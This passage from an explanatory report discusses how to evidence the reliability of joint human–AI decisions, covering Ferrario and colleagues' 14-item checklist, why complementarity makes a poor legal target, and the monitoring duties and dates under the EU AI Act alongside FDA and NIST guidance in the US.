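Ferrario and colleagues propose a minimal checklist of 14 items that an organisation should document. They sort the items into computational reliabilism's three families of evidence: performance, scientific fit and institutional practice. Some items belong to two of them. The last column shows where an assessor could find the evidence:

| Item | Family | Source of evidence |
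|---|---|---|
| Human-alone, AI-alone and joint performance | Performance | Labelled record |
| Complementarity, its size and stability | Performance | Labelled record |
| Performance in subgroups | Performance | Labelled record |
| Whether the gain is worth its cost | Performance, practice | Record for the gain; policy for what counts as worthwhile |
| Protocol | Performance, practice | Record for the order of answers; written rules for the rest |
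| Handling of uncertainty | Performance, scientific fit | Record for what happened to uncertain cases; policy for what should have happened |
| Validity of the target, labels and features | Scientific fit | Research and expert argument |
| Fairness of the target | Scientific fit | Expert and ethical argument |
| Scope and conditions of use | Scientific fit, practice | Record for past cases; documents for cases to refuse |
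| User competence | Practice | Training records and tests |
| Cost of the interaction | Practice | Timings, staff hours and accounts |
| Updates and drift | Practice | Version history and retesting plans |
| Monitoring and accountability | Practice | Incident reports, audits and assigned duties |
| Fairness audits | Practice | Audit reports and remedies |

An assessor can read only three of the 14 items directly from a labelled record. Even a very large record can't show that its labels are right. If a court uses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, someone has to justify that choice on grounds outside the data. A low error rate also doesn't show that anyone would act if it rose.

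The checklist includes the three error rates but not their confidence intervals, the number of cases, or the share of outcomes that are missing. Its item on uncertainty concerns doubt about individual predictions. A hospital could fill in every line and still report a 2-point gain that was due to chance. It could also document an incident-reporting scheme that nobody uses. Ferrario and colleagues call the list minimal and expect items to be added in some fields. The components in the earlier table would be a good start.

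They also don't assign fixed weights to the families, because they think the right weights depend on the setting. The forensic laboratory described earlier, for example, relies mainly on institutional practice. This flexibility is reasonable, but an organisation could exploit it by offering thorough paperwork instead of collecting outcome data.

### Why complementarity makes a poor legal target

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, since a pair can achieve it and still be wrong too often.

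Suppose doctors alone err on 14% of cases and a hospital can choose between two AI systems. The weaker one errs on 12%, and doctors who use it err on 10%. The stronger one errs on 7%, and doctors who use it err on 8%. Only the weaker system produces complementarity, meaning that doctors using it err less than either the doctors or the system alone. A legal target for complementarity would therefore push the hospital towards the weaker system, even though doctors make fewer errors with the stronger one. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point would also meet the target, just as a gain of 10 points would.

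There is still a good reason to make organisations report how people using an AI perform compared with the AI alone. With the stronger system, doctors using the AI make one more error per 100 cases than the AI would alone, and a hospital that knew this could look for a better protocol. Ferrario and colleagues want complementarity on the checklist to help identify problems like this.

For high-stakes uses, they would rather have regulators require monitoring, incident reports, records of updates, criteria for when to retest, and continued training. They add a principle of proportionality, under which the benefit of the interaction should match the burden it puts on people and institutions. If the benefit is small or fragile, regulators should set narrower limits on use and strengthen oversight.

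### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. Its monitoring duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include some tools for courts, because their uses are listed in the Act's Annex III, and many medical devices, because they fall under product laws listed in Annex I.

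*Article 72* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to have a written monitoring plan. Where product law already requires a monitoring system and plan, as it does for medical devices, providers can build these duties into them.

This duty covers the AI system. The article mentions interaction with other AI systems but not with users. It covers the joint procedure only indirectly, because providers must also check that the system still meets the Act's other requirements, which include effective human oversight. A provider might therefore study whether users still catch the AI's mistakes, but the article doesn't oblige it to estimate a joint error. The provider would also need data from deployers, since a software company rarely sees the final decision or what happened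 to the patient.

Deployers' duties relate more closely to the joint human–AI procedure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A hospital could do all this and still not know how often its staff's final decisions are wrong, unless the provider's instructions required it to measure this.

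Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. These logs may contain the AI's output but not the doctor's first answer, her final decision or the outcome. Six months is also much shorter than the two years over which the Swedish screening trial counted interval cancers. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months might have no AI outputs left to compare with those outcomes, so it has a good argument that the system's purpose calls for a longer period.

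### When the EU duties apply

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed much of this. According to *Article 113*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended text, the part of the Act containing Article 26 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

The amendments do not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably binds few providers yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most of the requirements that providers would check, start only on the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

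Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. According to the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that changed its protocol or replaced half its doctors would not have changed the system's design, so an exempt system would presumably stay exempt, even though the old evidence about joint error no longer described how the clinic worked.

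### What US guidance expects

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Dolin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the FDA's guidelines for software as a medical device emphasise continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. FDA guidance is generally not binding. As mentioned earlier, only a small share of registered tools had a monitoring plan, which suggests that the guidelines had not made such plans routine.

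As Dolin and colleagues describe it, this evaluates the model. A manufacturer could follow this approach by tracking the AI-alone error without learning what doctors decide after seeing the output.

Pan and colleagues also point to the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. They describe it as guidance on accountability, control of changes, the context of use, measurement and mitigation. The framework is voluntary and broad enough to cover the joint human–AI procedure. A hospital could use it to organise the monitoring of its doctors' final decisions, but whether to measure those decisions would be up to the hospital.
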